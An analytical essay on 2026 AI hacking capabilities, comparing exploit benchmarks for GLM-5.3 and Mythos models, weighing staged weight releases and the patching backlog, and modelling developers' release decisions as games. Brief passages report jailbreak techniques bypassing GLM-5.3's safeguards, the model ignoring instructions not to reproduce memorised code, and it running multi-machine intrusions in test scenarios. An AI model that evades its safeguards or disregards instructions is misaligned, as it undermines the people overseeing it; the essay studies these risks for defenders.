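| CTF-Archive, from CAISI | 39.3% | – | – | GPT-5.5: 70.5% |
| ExploitBench, from CAISI | 21.4% | – | – | Mythos Preview: 57.2% |
| ExploitBench, from UK AISI and CAISI | 24% | 32% | – | Average: 76.2% |
| "The Last Ones", from UK AISI and CAISI | 11 of 32 steps | 17 of 32 steps | – | Average: 28.5 steps |
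| ExploitBench, from Z.ai | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| ExploitGym in six hours, from Z.ai | 39 of 869 | 70 of 869 | 130 of 869 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 293 of 869 |
| CyberGym, from Z.ai | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |

Part of GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3 on ExploitGym may come from speed. Z.ai limited the time for each task and adjusted it for how fast each model usually runs, which is 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. In six hours GLM-5.3 could therefore read and write nearly three times as much. That speed helps an attacker in a hurry, but it matters much less to someone who can leave a model running for a week.

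### Later tests disagree about how close it is

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that CAISI's parent agency called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

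Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is good at building complete exploits by itself. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *GLM-5.3*, Blanco's (2026) Spanish-language article on the debate. A difference of six successes could easily be due to chance.

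GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with the model Anthropic gave Glasswing's first partners in April, but the partners had since moved on to models that succeeded several times as often. In what looks like the same test, Mythos 5 had produced complete exploits in 132 of 410 runs and Mythos 5.1 in 222.

Z.ai's figures make GLM-5.3 look weaker than Anthropic's do. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, about 20 points below the 74.2% that OpenAI's launch table gave Mythos Preview. One possible reason is that ExploitBench awards points for partial progress, where Mythos Preview may have been further ahead, while Anthropic counted only finished exploits. Anthropic may also have found a better way to run GLM-5.3 than Z.ai did.

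GLM-5.3 did less well on whole attacks, completing three of the 13 scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench at least once. Irregular had never recorded a better result from an open-weight model. In those three scenarios, GLM-5.3 started from a foothold in one application, reached internal services, built its own connections through the network, worked across several machines and took the target data, writing and repairing its own scripts as it went (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 had done best on short, self-contained problems.

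GLM-5.3 succeeded in three of 13 scenarios, so its average success rate can't have been higher than 23%. Mythos Preview had averaged 29.2% on the benchmark and GPT-6 Astra 59%, though the set of scenarios varies between tests. GLM-5.3 was therefore probably still somewhat behind Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, at carrying out whole attacks.

Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model recalled the original code from training, which helped it see what had changed. It repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when told not to. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so this doesn't necessarily change how the models rank. But it suggests that a test like CyberGym, built from known flaws in public code, may overstate how well any of them would do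 on a private program.

Two more organisations assessed GLM-5.3 in the autumn. Tests published by Japan's AI Safety Institute on 30 October found the model more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That supports Z.ai's own claim. Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months, longer than CAISI had. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch's index of hacking tests.

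CAISI's four-month estimate implies that an open-weight model had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview by August, because four months before mid-August is mid-April, just after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch's estimate of six to seven months implies that none had, because the best model in January or February was no better than Opus 4.6. Anthropic's exploit test supports CAISI's estimate, while Irregular's scenarios somewhat favour Epoch's. Most likely, GLM-5.3 had caught up at building exploits when given the flaw, but not at running an attack from start to finish.

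If so, defenders lost their head start in building exploits at the level of Mythos Preview when Z.ai published the weights at the end of August, about 143 days after the Glasswing announcement. The organisations that joined Glasswing on 2 June had a head start of less than 90 days. In April, Anthropic's chief executive had suggested that Chinese developers and open models might take six to 12 months to reach that level.

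### How Z.ai staged the release

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai announced three steps on 14 August. A small group of launch partners would get access first, and the group would grow "through a consistent and responsible process". Only verified users in a trusted-access programme would get the most sensitive hacking functions. Z.ai would release the weights in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards.

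GLM-5.3 was already on sale through Z.ai's service and through a coding subscription that started at $18 a month. So for two weeks Z.ai's arrangement resembled OpenAI's, with a guarded public service and fuller access for vetted users. Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while it was still withholding those of the full model. Flash is presumably less capable at hacking, because it has 320 billion parameters and the full model has 753 billion.

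Most of Z.ai's safeguards for GLM-5.3 stopped working once it published the full weights. Z.ai had built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's activity, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, but only the training carries over to downloaded copies. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Irregular's testers didn't need any technique, because GLM-5.3 refused none of their tasks. A trusted-access programme for the sensitive functions has little point when anyone can get the same functions by downloading the model.

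Z.ai can't reverse any of this. The model's Hugging Face page at one point showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions, which other people make so that a model can run on cheaper hardware.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic write that Glasswing gave defenders a head start before attackers had similar models, and add, "But those models have now arrived." Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers think Z.ai's models are unsafe. But Anthropic was also admitting that its own head start was over, and CAISI, which has no commercial stake, had reached a similar view of Z.ai's model twelve days earlier.

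Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, was less alarmed. According to Blanco, Lambert observed that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of immediate disaster. But an attacker who runs the model on their own hardware leaves no record with Z.ai, and investigators often can't tell from an exploit whether a model wrote it, let alone which one. Five or six weeks is also a short time for a criminal group to adopt a new tool, use it and get caught.

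### Whether a norm is spreading

Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety publicly as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. He took Z.ai's doing so as a sign that Chinese companies were getting more sophisticated about the risks of open models. The wording of Z.ai's announcement echoed Anthropic's, so the Beijing company evidently knew of the idea of giving defenders a model first.

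One release by one company is weak evidence of a norm. Z.ai's 14-day gap was only three days longer than the one Moonshot had planned for Kimi K3, apparently without offering a safety reason. A company that sells access also has a commercial reason to delay, since it earns more while nobody can download the model. Better evidence of caution would be a Chinese developer holding back a model for longer than suits it commercially, or keeping one closed because of its hacking ability, but Z.ai did neither. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne that Chinese AI needed more safety testing and stronger checks. He expected the leading laboratories, which he called tightly governed, to make corrections.

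A November report on Chinese AI models from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) gives a reason to expect the opposite. In it, two committee chairs argue that open-weight distribution is a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make the world dependent on Chinese technology. An annex covers Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. The report is advocacy, since the chairs want Washington to build up an American alternative. But if they are right, a Chinese company that kept its best model closed for months would be working against government policy, and Z.ai's two weeks may be close to the longest it could wait.

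The chairs also say that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, meaning that developers train their own models on the answers of better ones. If that is true of hacking, staged release has the second benefit of lengthening the matching lag, because a rival can't learn from a model it can't use. GLM-5.3 doesn't fit this theory well. Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview to the public, and Fable 5 passes hacking requests to a weaker model, yet Z.ai roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits within five months. Z.ai may still have learned a good deal from other American models, or from general coding answers that no classifier would block.

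### What two weeks can achieve

A government laboratory can run a quick test in two weeks if it gets access immediately. UK AISI and CAISI did this with Kimi K3 and told the public, before the planned release of the weights, that the model was well behind. But because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their evaluations, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

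GLM-5.3 was a much stronger model, but the outside results came too late to affect its release. CAISI published about three weeks after the weights came out, Anthropic about a month after, and Irregular and the Japanese institute about two months after. Z.ai based its decision to release mostly on its own assessment and that of partners it had picked. If an outside tester had found something alarming in September, Z.ai could have done nothing about it because the weights were already public.

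Two weeks also did little to clear the backlog of flaws. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, reports that Z.ai and its partners had found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. noze notes that Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them, or about 2%, by 18 August. Z.ai would have had to disclose nearly 240 a day to finish before publishing the weights, and the maintainers would still have had to fix them.

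Z.ai spent 129 of the 143 days between the Glasswing announcement and the release of the weights on development, and held the weights back for only the other 14. If it had waited three months, defenders would have gained at most three months, and less if another open-weight developer had reached the same level sooner. Moonshot and DeepSeek would have had strong commercial reasons to get there first.

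Z.ai's delay was therefore most useful as a precedent. It showed that a Chinese company can hold back a model's weights on safety grounds, say so publicly and still have a successful launch. That may make a longer delay easier for the next company, though no developer had yet followed with a delay long enough for maintainers to patch their software.

### 360 and the duty to report flaws

The Chinese company 360 claimed results like those of Mythos in April, within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. It said that its AI system had found close to 1,000 previously unknown flaws, more than 50 of them serious, in products including Windows, Microsoft Office and Android. Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, analysed these claims for the research group Natto Thoughts. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* summarises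 the analysis.

360 built the system from several cooperating AI agents and, with its help, won first place at the Tianfu Cup, a large Chinese hacking contest. The company says the system helped find about half of the flaws it identified there, and that an agent took minutes to spot a critical flaw in Office that had gone unnoticed for about eight years.

At least one of 360's claims looks doubtful. The company took credit for finding a flaw in the core of Windows that Microsoft attributes to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. Benincasa judged 360's abilities significant but did not think they matched the reasoning described for Mythos. He found a closer parallel in Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the search for flaws but does not do the whole search by itself. In June, 360 claimed that a system called Tulongfeng had matched Mythos by combining AI models with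 security data and automated tools. Baptista and Chen note that nobody had independently verified this.

Outsiders also had trouble checking Anthropic's numbers in April. SecurityWeek mentions critics who could find only a few dozen publicly registered flaws credited to Anthropic, and just one credited to Glasswing. According to Insurance Journal, Benincasa thinks that even if 360 exaggerates, AI is becoming a way to find flaws on a large scale, and Chinese companies are well placed to use it.

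Benincasa was more worried about what happens after a Chinese company finds a flaw. Chinese law requires companies and researchers to report flaws to government agencies before disclosing them publicly. The rules, in force since September 2021, give the maker of an affected product two days to report to the industry ministry. Benincasa argues that security agencies can use the reports to break into systems, so progress in finding flaws can also make their attacks more effective. He thinks this gives China an advantage over most democratic countries, which have no such arrangement.

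This changes who benefits when a Chinese developer gives its model to selected partners first. The partners that tested GLM-5.3 included Tsinghua and Nankai universities, the security companies Qi An Xin and Venustech, and a Tencent laboratory, all of them Chinese. Many of the flaws they found were in American products used worldwide. If the reporting rule works as Benincasa describes, Chinese agencies may have learned of flaws in Windows and macOS months before most users could install a patch. Z.ai may well have told Microsoft and Apple promptly too, but until the patches arrived, the Chinese state would still have known of specific flaws that left their customers exposed.

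A staged release in China works against criminals much as one in America does, because both keep the strongest tools from the public for a while. But it may also do the reverse of what Glasswing intended, by giving the Chinese state, a capable attacker, flaws before most defenders hear of them. If 360's system was even half as productive as the company says, Chinese agencies had a growing supply of AI-found flaws by April 2026, so American defenders never had much of a head start over them in finding flaws, whatever Anthropic did with Mythos.

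## How much a few weeks or months are worth to defenders

Delaying a rival's release by a few weeks helps little if defenders have already fixed the flaws that matter, since the release would then do little harm, or if the repairs would take years. Between these extremes, the value of a delay depends on how fast defenders get from finding a flaw to having the patch installed.

### From finding a flaw to installing the patch

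Finding flaws now takes less time than verifying, disclosing and patching them, which Anthropic named as the new bottleneck. Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May 2026, 45 days after Glasswing began. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. In a separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, Anthropic found 23,019 suspected flaws that nobody had yet checked.

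Confirming a flaw takes an expert's time, so thousands of candidates make a long queue. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that curl's maintainer, Stenberg, spent hours checking five flaws that Mythos had labelled as confirmed, after which only one, of low severity, remained. In June, Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that sending maintainers 1,596 reports had taken about 60 days, and that clearing the remaining candidates at that pace would take about 2.4 years. In October the total was more than 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

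Reports then have to reach the maintainers. By 2 November, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of these had gone to maintainers. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 directly, without the firms' check. It normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly.

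In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. The typical flaw takes longer, because that average can include only flaws that already had a patch, and only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported by then did. A finished patch may then wait for the next scheduled release. Microsoft ships most of its fixes once a month, which adds about two weeks on average.

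Installing patches takes longer still. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws known to be under attack and 107 days to patch others. The data date from February 2026, before Mythos Preview, so the pace may have changed. Some flaws stay open far longer. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that at 1,293 firms, between 86% and 97% of open serious flaws were more than 90 days old. Such counts overrepresent old flaws because they leave out those that firms fix quickly.

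A patch takes two weeks to write, two more to ship and 87 days to install. That adds up to nearly four months, not counting time spent in the queue for confirmation.

Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, so their work didn't depend on a head start.

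### What Glasswing found and what it fixed

The number of known flaws kept growing. In October, Anthropic said that Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that its open-source scanning had added 5,500 by October (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. The figures come from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. However, the figures don't show how many flaws were fixed. Anthropic (2026) launched a programme to support defenders two days later and conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

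The best public evidence on repairs is Anthropic's ledger of flaws in open-source software. Each entry starts as a hash, a digital fingerprint of the report, so outsiders can later check that Anthropic hasn't altered the details. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that of the ledger's 7,349 entries on 2 November, 217 were marked fixed, 4,866 had gone to maintainers but weren't marked fixed, and 193 had yet to be reported. The other 2,073 were duplicates or withdrawn. VulnCheck, a security company that has tracked the ledger since it appeared, calls these results "a staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and notes that the number fixed had risen by only 15 since September.

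The ledger leaves out a good deal:

- Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products without reporting to it, and these repairs may well be the larger part of what Glasswing achieved.
- Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, nearly three times the number marked fixed in the ledger. The dashboard figure was 421 in September, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so it rose by 208 while the ledger's rose by 15.
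- About 30,600 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates are not in the ledger, and nobody knows how many of them are real.
- A patch counts as soon as the maintainer releases it, whether or not anyone has installed it.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second report of one of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, therefore also reads too much into the duplicates when it treats them as flaws that someone else found while Anthropic's reports sat in the queue. The worry that others will find the same flaws is still reasonable, since Garrity found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

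By the more generous count, maintainers had patched only 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. In June, when the share was lower, Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Some reports also need no patch. Stenberg received 45 from Anthropic in the autumn, and of the 34 he had published, 19 described no vulnerability, six were of low severity and nine had not yet been judged.

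Other projects have sent fewer reports and had a larger share of them fixed. The security firm Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs reported across 70 codebases, with 466 fixes merged, or 23%. Cornelißen's scanning service checks each finding and attaches proof before a maintainer sees it, and 80% of its 120 reports have led to a fix. Neither figure is strictly comparable with Anthropic's, but both suggest that maintainers can handle more reports when the sender has done more of the work.

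### A worked example

Suppose that open-source software contains 4,000 serious flaws that a Mythos-class model can find. This rounds up Anthropic's May estimate of nearly 3,900 for the projects it had scanned. Suppose also that maintainers patch 100 a month. The dashboard total rose from 97 patches on 22 May (Openwall, 2026) to 629 by 2 November, or about 99 a month for flaws of all severities. Finally, suppose that a typical organisation installs each patch three months after its release, and that no new flaws appear.

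Let r be the number of patches a month, T the length of the head start and L the installation delay, both in months. When attackers get the model, maintainers have patched r × T flaws, but the typical organisation has closed only

r × (T − L)

of them, or none if T is shorter than L.

The order of repair matters because some flaws are much more dangerous than others. In *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact subset of known flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of the 4,000 flaws account for 80% of the danger and the other 3,800 share the rest equally. If maintainers work in random order, the share of danger they remove will, on average, equal the share of flaws they fix.

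| Head start | Danger removed, random order: patched | Random order: installed | Most dangerous first: patched | Most dangerous first: installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1.8% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| 4 months | 10% | 2.5% | 81% | 40% |
| 12 months | 30% | 22.5% | 85% | 84% |

If flaws are fixed in random order, most of the danger remains even after a year. If the most dangerous flaws are fixed first, the typical organisation gets nearly all the benefit in the fourth and fifth months, when the patches for the 200 worst flaws take effect. Each of those two months removes 40% of the danger, and each later month removes about half a percent. On these assumptions, patching during the 143 days between the Glasswing announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights would have removed about 68% of the danger. A rival release after three weeks would have come before the typical organisation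 had installed any of the patches.

These percentages make defenders look safer than they are, because an attacker needs only one open flaw to get in. Half of the 200 worst flaws are still open after four months, so an organisation whose systems contain three of them, picked at random, has a one-in-eight chance of having closed all three.

Maintainers also can't be sure which flaws are the worst. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Claude's ratings are little use for deciding what to fix first when so many flaws are rated near the top. If maintainers could recognise only half of the 200 worst flaws in advance, a 12-month head start would remove 52% of the danger instead of 84%.

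### When faster patching beats a longer head start

Suppose a typical organisation repairs r flaws a month, has a head start of T months and takes L months to install patches. If T is greater than L, it closes r × (T − L) flaws during the head start. Adding a month to the head start or installing patches a month sooner would each close r more. Doubling the repair rate would close r × (T − L) more, so it closes more flaws than x extra months of head start whenever T − L is greater than x.

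Doubling the rate helps as much as nine more months of waiting if the head start is 12 months, but only as much as one more month if it is four. With a three-week head start, doubling the rate doesn't help the typical organisation, because no patch gets installed in time. Cutting the installation delay to one week would help even with only three weeks, because two weeks' worth of patches would be installed, fixing about 47 flaws. If these were among the worst flaws, 19% of the danger would be gone.

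Faster patching can also make a longer delay unnecessary. If maintainers could patch 1,000 flaws a month, they would finish all 4,000 in four months, and the typical organisation would have installed all the patches by month seven. A rival model released in month seven would then do no more harm than one released in month 12.

Defenders can speed up repairs without any rival's consent, but doing so has drawbacks. The Hacker News cites work by 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, so people still have to review them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and the curl project now accepts reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public because it receives so many.

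In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, called for much the same priorities in an open letter. "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses," they wrote. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* reports that they thought organisations had only months to prepare. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* reports that they also predicted more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the months ahead. They asked every organisation to fix its highest-risk weaknesses, security companies to make AI defences usable by operators of critical infrastructure, governments to pay for cyber defence, and AI developers to offer funding, training and, during major incidents, their most capable models.

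The letter is good evidence that the industry, including competing developers, expected the head start to be short. It is weaker evidence of how short, because the signatories gave no date and many of them sell the defences they recommend. They also made no commitments and set no deadlines. If they were right that only months remained, an organisation that takes three months to install a patch had to start patching faster almost at once.

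### Patches also show attackers where to look

A Mythos-class model can quickly turn a published patch into an exploit, so a rush of patches might help attackers more than it helps organisations that are slow to install them. The security company Rapid7 found that attackers took an average of three days to exploit serious flaws after disclosure, and that 71% of exploitation started within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The typical organisation is then exposed for nearly three months.

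Rapid7's figures cover only 43 flaws that attackers had newly begun to exploit. In *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, Heaton (2026) examined 1,656 flaws in a US government catalogue and found a median of 272 days between publication and confirmed exploitation. Attackers had exploited about one in eight by the day of publication, but for 46.9%, confirmation came more than a year later. Confirmation can come long after the first attack, so the true gaps are probably shorter.

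In the worked example, the number of flaws that are public but not yet closed at the typical organisation settles at r × L, or 300. Doubling the rate of repair raises it to 600. Cutting the installation delay to one month instead lowers it to 100. Faster patching without faster installation therefore leaves more public flaws open, which does the most harm if the patches come out just before attackers get the model.

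Holding patches back would usually be worse. It would leave even the quickest organisations exposed, and attackers with an equally good model could find many of the flaws without seeing the patches. The objection better supports publishing patches early in the head start, while attackers still need days or weeks to turn them into exploits.

So far attackers have made little use of the flaws Anthropic revealed. VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to the company and found that attackers had exploited two, in the publishing system Ghost and the file server Rejetto HFS. VulnCheck thinks this suggests the danger was exaggerated. Defenders may also have patched the worst flaws in time. After seven months it is too early to tell, because attackers took more than a year to exploit many of the flaws in Heaton's study.

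## Why a developer would wait, or stop waiting, when rivals are close

Each developer decides for itself when to release a model, so defenders have no say in how long a head start they get, however fast they patch. A developer that waits loses something by doing so, while most of the benefit goes to others. How long it keeps waiting depends on how much it loses and on what it expects its rivals to do.

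### What waiting costs and what it brings

The most obvious cost of waiting is lost sales. Anthropic earned some revenue from Mythos Preview while withholding it, because Glasswing partners who used up their free allowance paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to ABI Research's *Anthropic Announces Limited Access Alliance, Project Glasswing*. But it had only about 50 such customers at first, and everyone else could go to a competitor.

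Strict safeguards on a released model also put customers off. Axios reports that in September Anthropic relaxed some of Fable's safeguards after customers complained about refusals. Both companies were then preparing to list their shares, so they had to persuade investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe.

Caution can slow research too. Besides its two-week training pause after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that tighter security had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring the company's models during training and testing takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A rival that skipped the monitoring could do about 20% more of that work on the same chips.

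Waiting should mean fewer attacks. The developer gets only a small part of that benefit directly, but it could expect lawsuits, frightened customers and probably new rules if criminals used its model to shut down a hospital. Releasing a model carries political risk even without an attack, as the US government's June order against Fable 5 showed.

Waiting also gives a developer time to build safeguards, which Anthropic did in the 63 days between announcing Glasswing and releasing Fable 5. It also saves scarce computing capacity, and ABI Research lists Anthropic's shortage of computing power among the reasons for the limited release. If Anthropic couldn't have served Mythos Preview to everyone anyway, it gave up less than it seemed to by holding the model back.

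Anthropic's chief executive believes that caution also attracts staff and customers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's responsible practices to compete for both. When new recruits have joined because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. He is hardly a neutral source, but the company's rising valuation gives his view some support. It went from $380 billion in February 2026 to as much as $800 billion soon after the Glasswing announcement. By June it was $965 billion, according to Dawn (2026), and Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing.

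Those figures show that a company can withhold its best model for two months without scaring off investors. They don't show that waiting raised the valuation, since the fame of Mythos and ordinary growth may explain the whole increase. ABI Research mentions cynics who see Glasswing as part of a business strategy. If they are right, Anthropic lost little by waiting, and other developers might too, at least until the public gets used to hearing that a new model is too dangerous to sell.

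### A game with two developers

A simple game shows how a rival's choice affects these drawbacks and benefits. Two developers with equally capable models each choose whether to wait or ship, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented and are for the first developer. The rival's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | Rival waits | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | 3 | −1 |
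| **Developer ships** | 1 + g | 0 |

If both developers wait, defenders get their head start and neither developer loses customers to the other. If both release their models, defenders lose the head start and neither developer gains an advantage. A developer that waits while the other releases loses customers without protecting anyone. A developer that releases while the other waits gets a payoff of 1 + g, where g is the commercial gain from having the market to itself.

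If g is 1, a developer that ships while its rival waits gets 2, less than the 3 it gets if both wait. It should therefore wait if it expects its rival to wait. If it expects its rival to ship, it should ship too, because shipping gets it 0 and waiting gets it −1. Both waiting and both shipping are stable outcomes, and game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither developer wants to ship while the other waits, but either may ship for fear that the other will.

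How much assurance a developer needs depends on g. If it thinks its rival will wait with probability p, waiting pays 3p − (1 − p) on average and shipping pays (1 + g)p. Waiting is better when

p > 1 / (3 − g)

When g is 1, the developer prefers to wait only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to wait. When g is 1.5, it has to be more than 67% sure. When g is 2 or more, it has no reason to prefer waiting, even if it is certain its rival will wait.

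If g is 4, shipping alone gives a developer 5, so shipping is better whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers ship and get 0 when they could have had 3 each by waiting. Neither developer can rely on a promise to wait unless something enforces it, such as a penalty of more than 2 for shipping alone.

Fear of retaliation can also make developers keep a promise if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose that after one breach both ship every time from then on. The developer that broke the promise gets 5 once and nothing afterwards, instead of 3 in every round. If it values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, keeping the promise is worth more when 3 / (1 − δ) is greater than 5, which means δ is above 0.4. Anthropic and OpenAI each release several models a year, so they face this choice often. But a company that badly needs good sales figures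 before a stock market listing may care much less about later rounds.

### Which game the companies were playing in 2026

Whether a developer would wait depends on whether it is selling the model with its hacking abilities blocked or unblocked. Most customers want help with ordinary coding and office work, so the blocked version probably brings in most of the money. Unblocking the hacking abilities would add little revenue, because legitimate security teams can apply for trusted access, and it would add substantial legal and political risk. So g is probably below 2 for the hacking abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic behaved as if it were, since each kept those abilities restricted even when the other was only weeks behind.

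Keeping a whole model off the market is different because the developer gives up nearly all the sales, so g could easily be above 2. OpenAI delayed Astra as a whole for a short time and its hacking abilities for longer, which is roughly what one would expect if holding back the whole model is a prisoner's dilemma and holding back the dangerous part is an assurance game.

In May, once GPT-5.5 was on sale, Anthropic was the lone waiter. The table implies that it should have released Mythos at once, but it waited about 40 more days. It may have been short of chips, or unwilling to release the model before the safeguards were ready. GPT-5.5 was also much worse than Mythos at building exploits, so waiting still protected something. Any of these would raise the lone waiter's payoff above −1. If that payoff rises above 0 and g is below 2, a developer does better to wait whatever its rival does.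 Amodei's "race to the top" is in effect a claim that recruits and customers can raise this payoff.

On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and describes Anthropic's latest steps as voluntary and unilateral. The pause did little commercial harm at first, because Anthropic had started selling Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier. It will do more once a competitor sells something clearly better. As of 5 December, it was too early to tell whether any rival would follow.

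The game looks different against a developer that publishes its weights. Z.ai wins users by letting them download its models, so it would lose much of its appeal by waiting long, and it has less to fear from American courts. Its g is probably high, and a promise from Anthropic to wait too would do little to change its decision.

### More developers and narrower leads

Having more developers makes it more likely that one will spoil the head start, even if none of them wants to profit from doing so. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want the best for everyone, but each must judge separately whether an action would do more good than harm. If any member can act alone, the one with the most optimistic estimate decides for the whole group. The larger the group, the more likely that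 someone's estimate is badly wrong.

Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an 80% chance of holding back, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so at least one probably won't, even though each is fairly cautious. For an 80% chance that all five hold back, each would need about a 96% chance of doing so.

Real developers don't decide independently, though. They look at the same benchmark scores, hear the same warnings from government testers and answer to similar investors. If their decisions always coincided, all five would hold back 80% of the time. But one developer's waiting could also make another more likely to ship, because the gain from shipping is largest when everyone else is waiting. In the extreme case, exactly one of the five would ship each time, and the chance of all five holding back would be zero.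 So if each developer holds back 80% of the time, the chance that all five do could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, and 33% is only a useful reference point. Once one developer has shipped, the rest also have less reason to wait.

The events of April partly fit the curse. Anthropic judged its model too dangerous to sell, while OpenAI judged that safeguards made a somewhat similar model safe enough. But this was not purely a difference of opinion, because the two models weren't equally dangerous and OpenAI had money at stake.

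A related model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), shows why a close rival makes caution harder. In it, teams race to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level s, the probability from 0 to 1 that its AI will cause no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Enmity, e, measures how much each team minds a rival winning safely, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

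If two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader can afford a safety level of only

s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. If it chose anything higher, the other team would gain by cutting its own safety far enough to overtake. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the lead doubles, the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity falls to 0.4, it is 50%.

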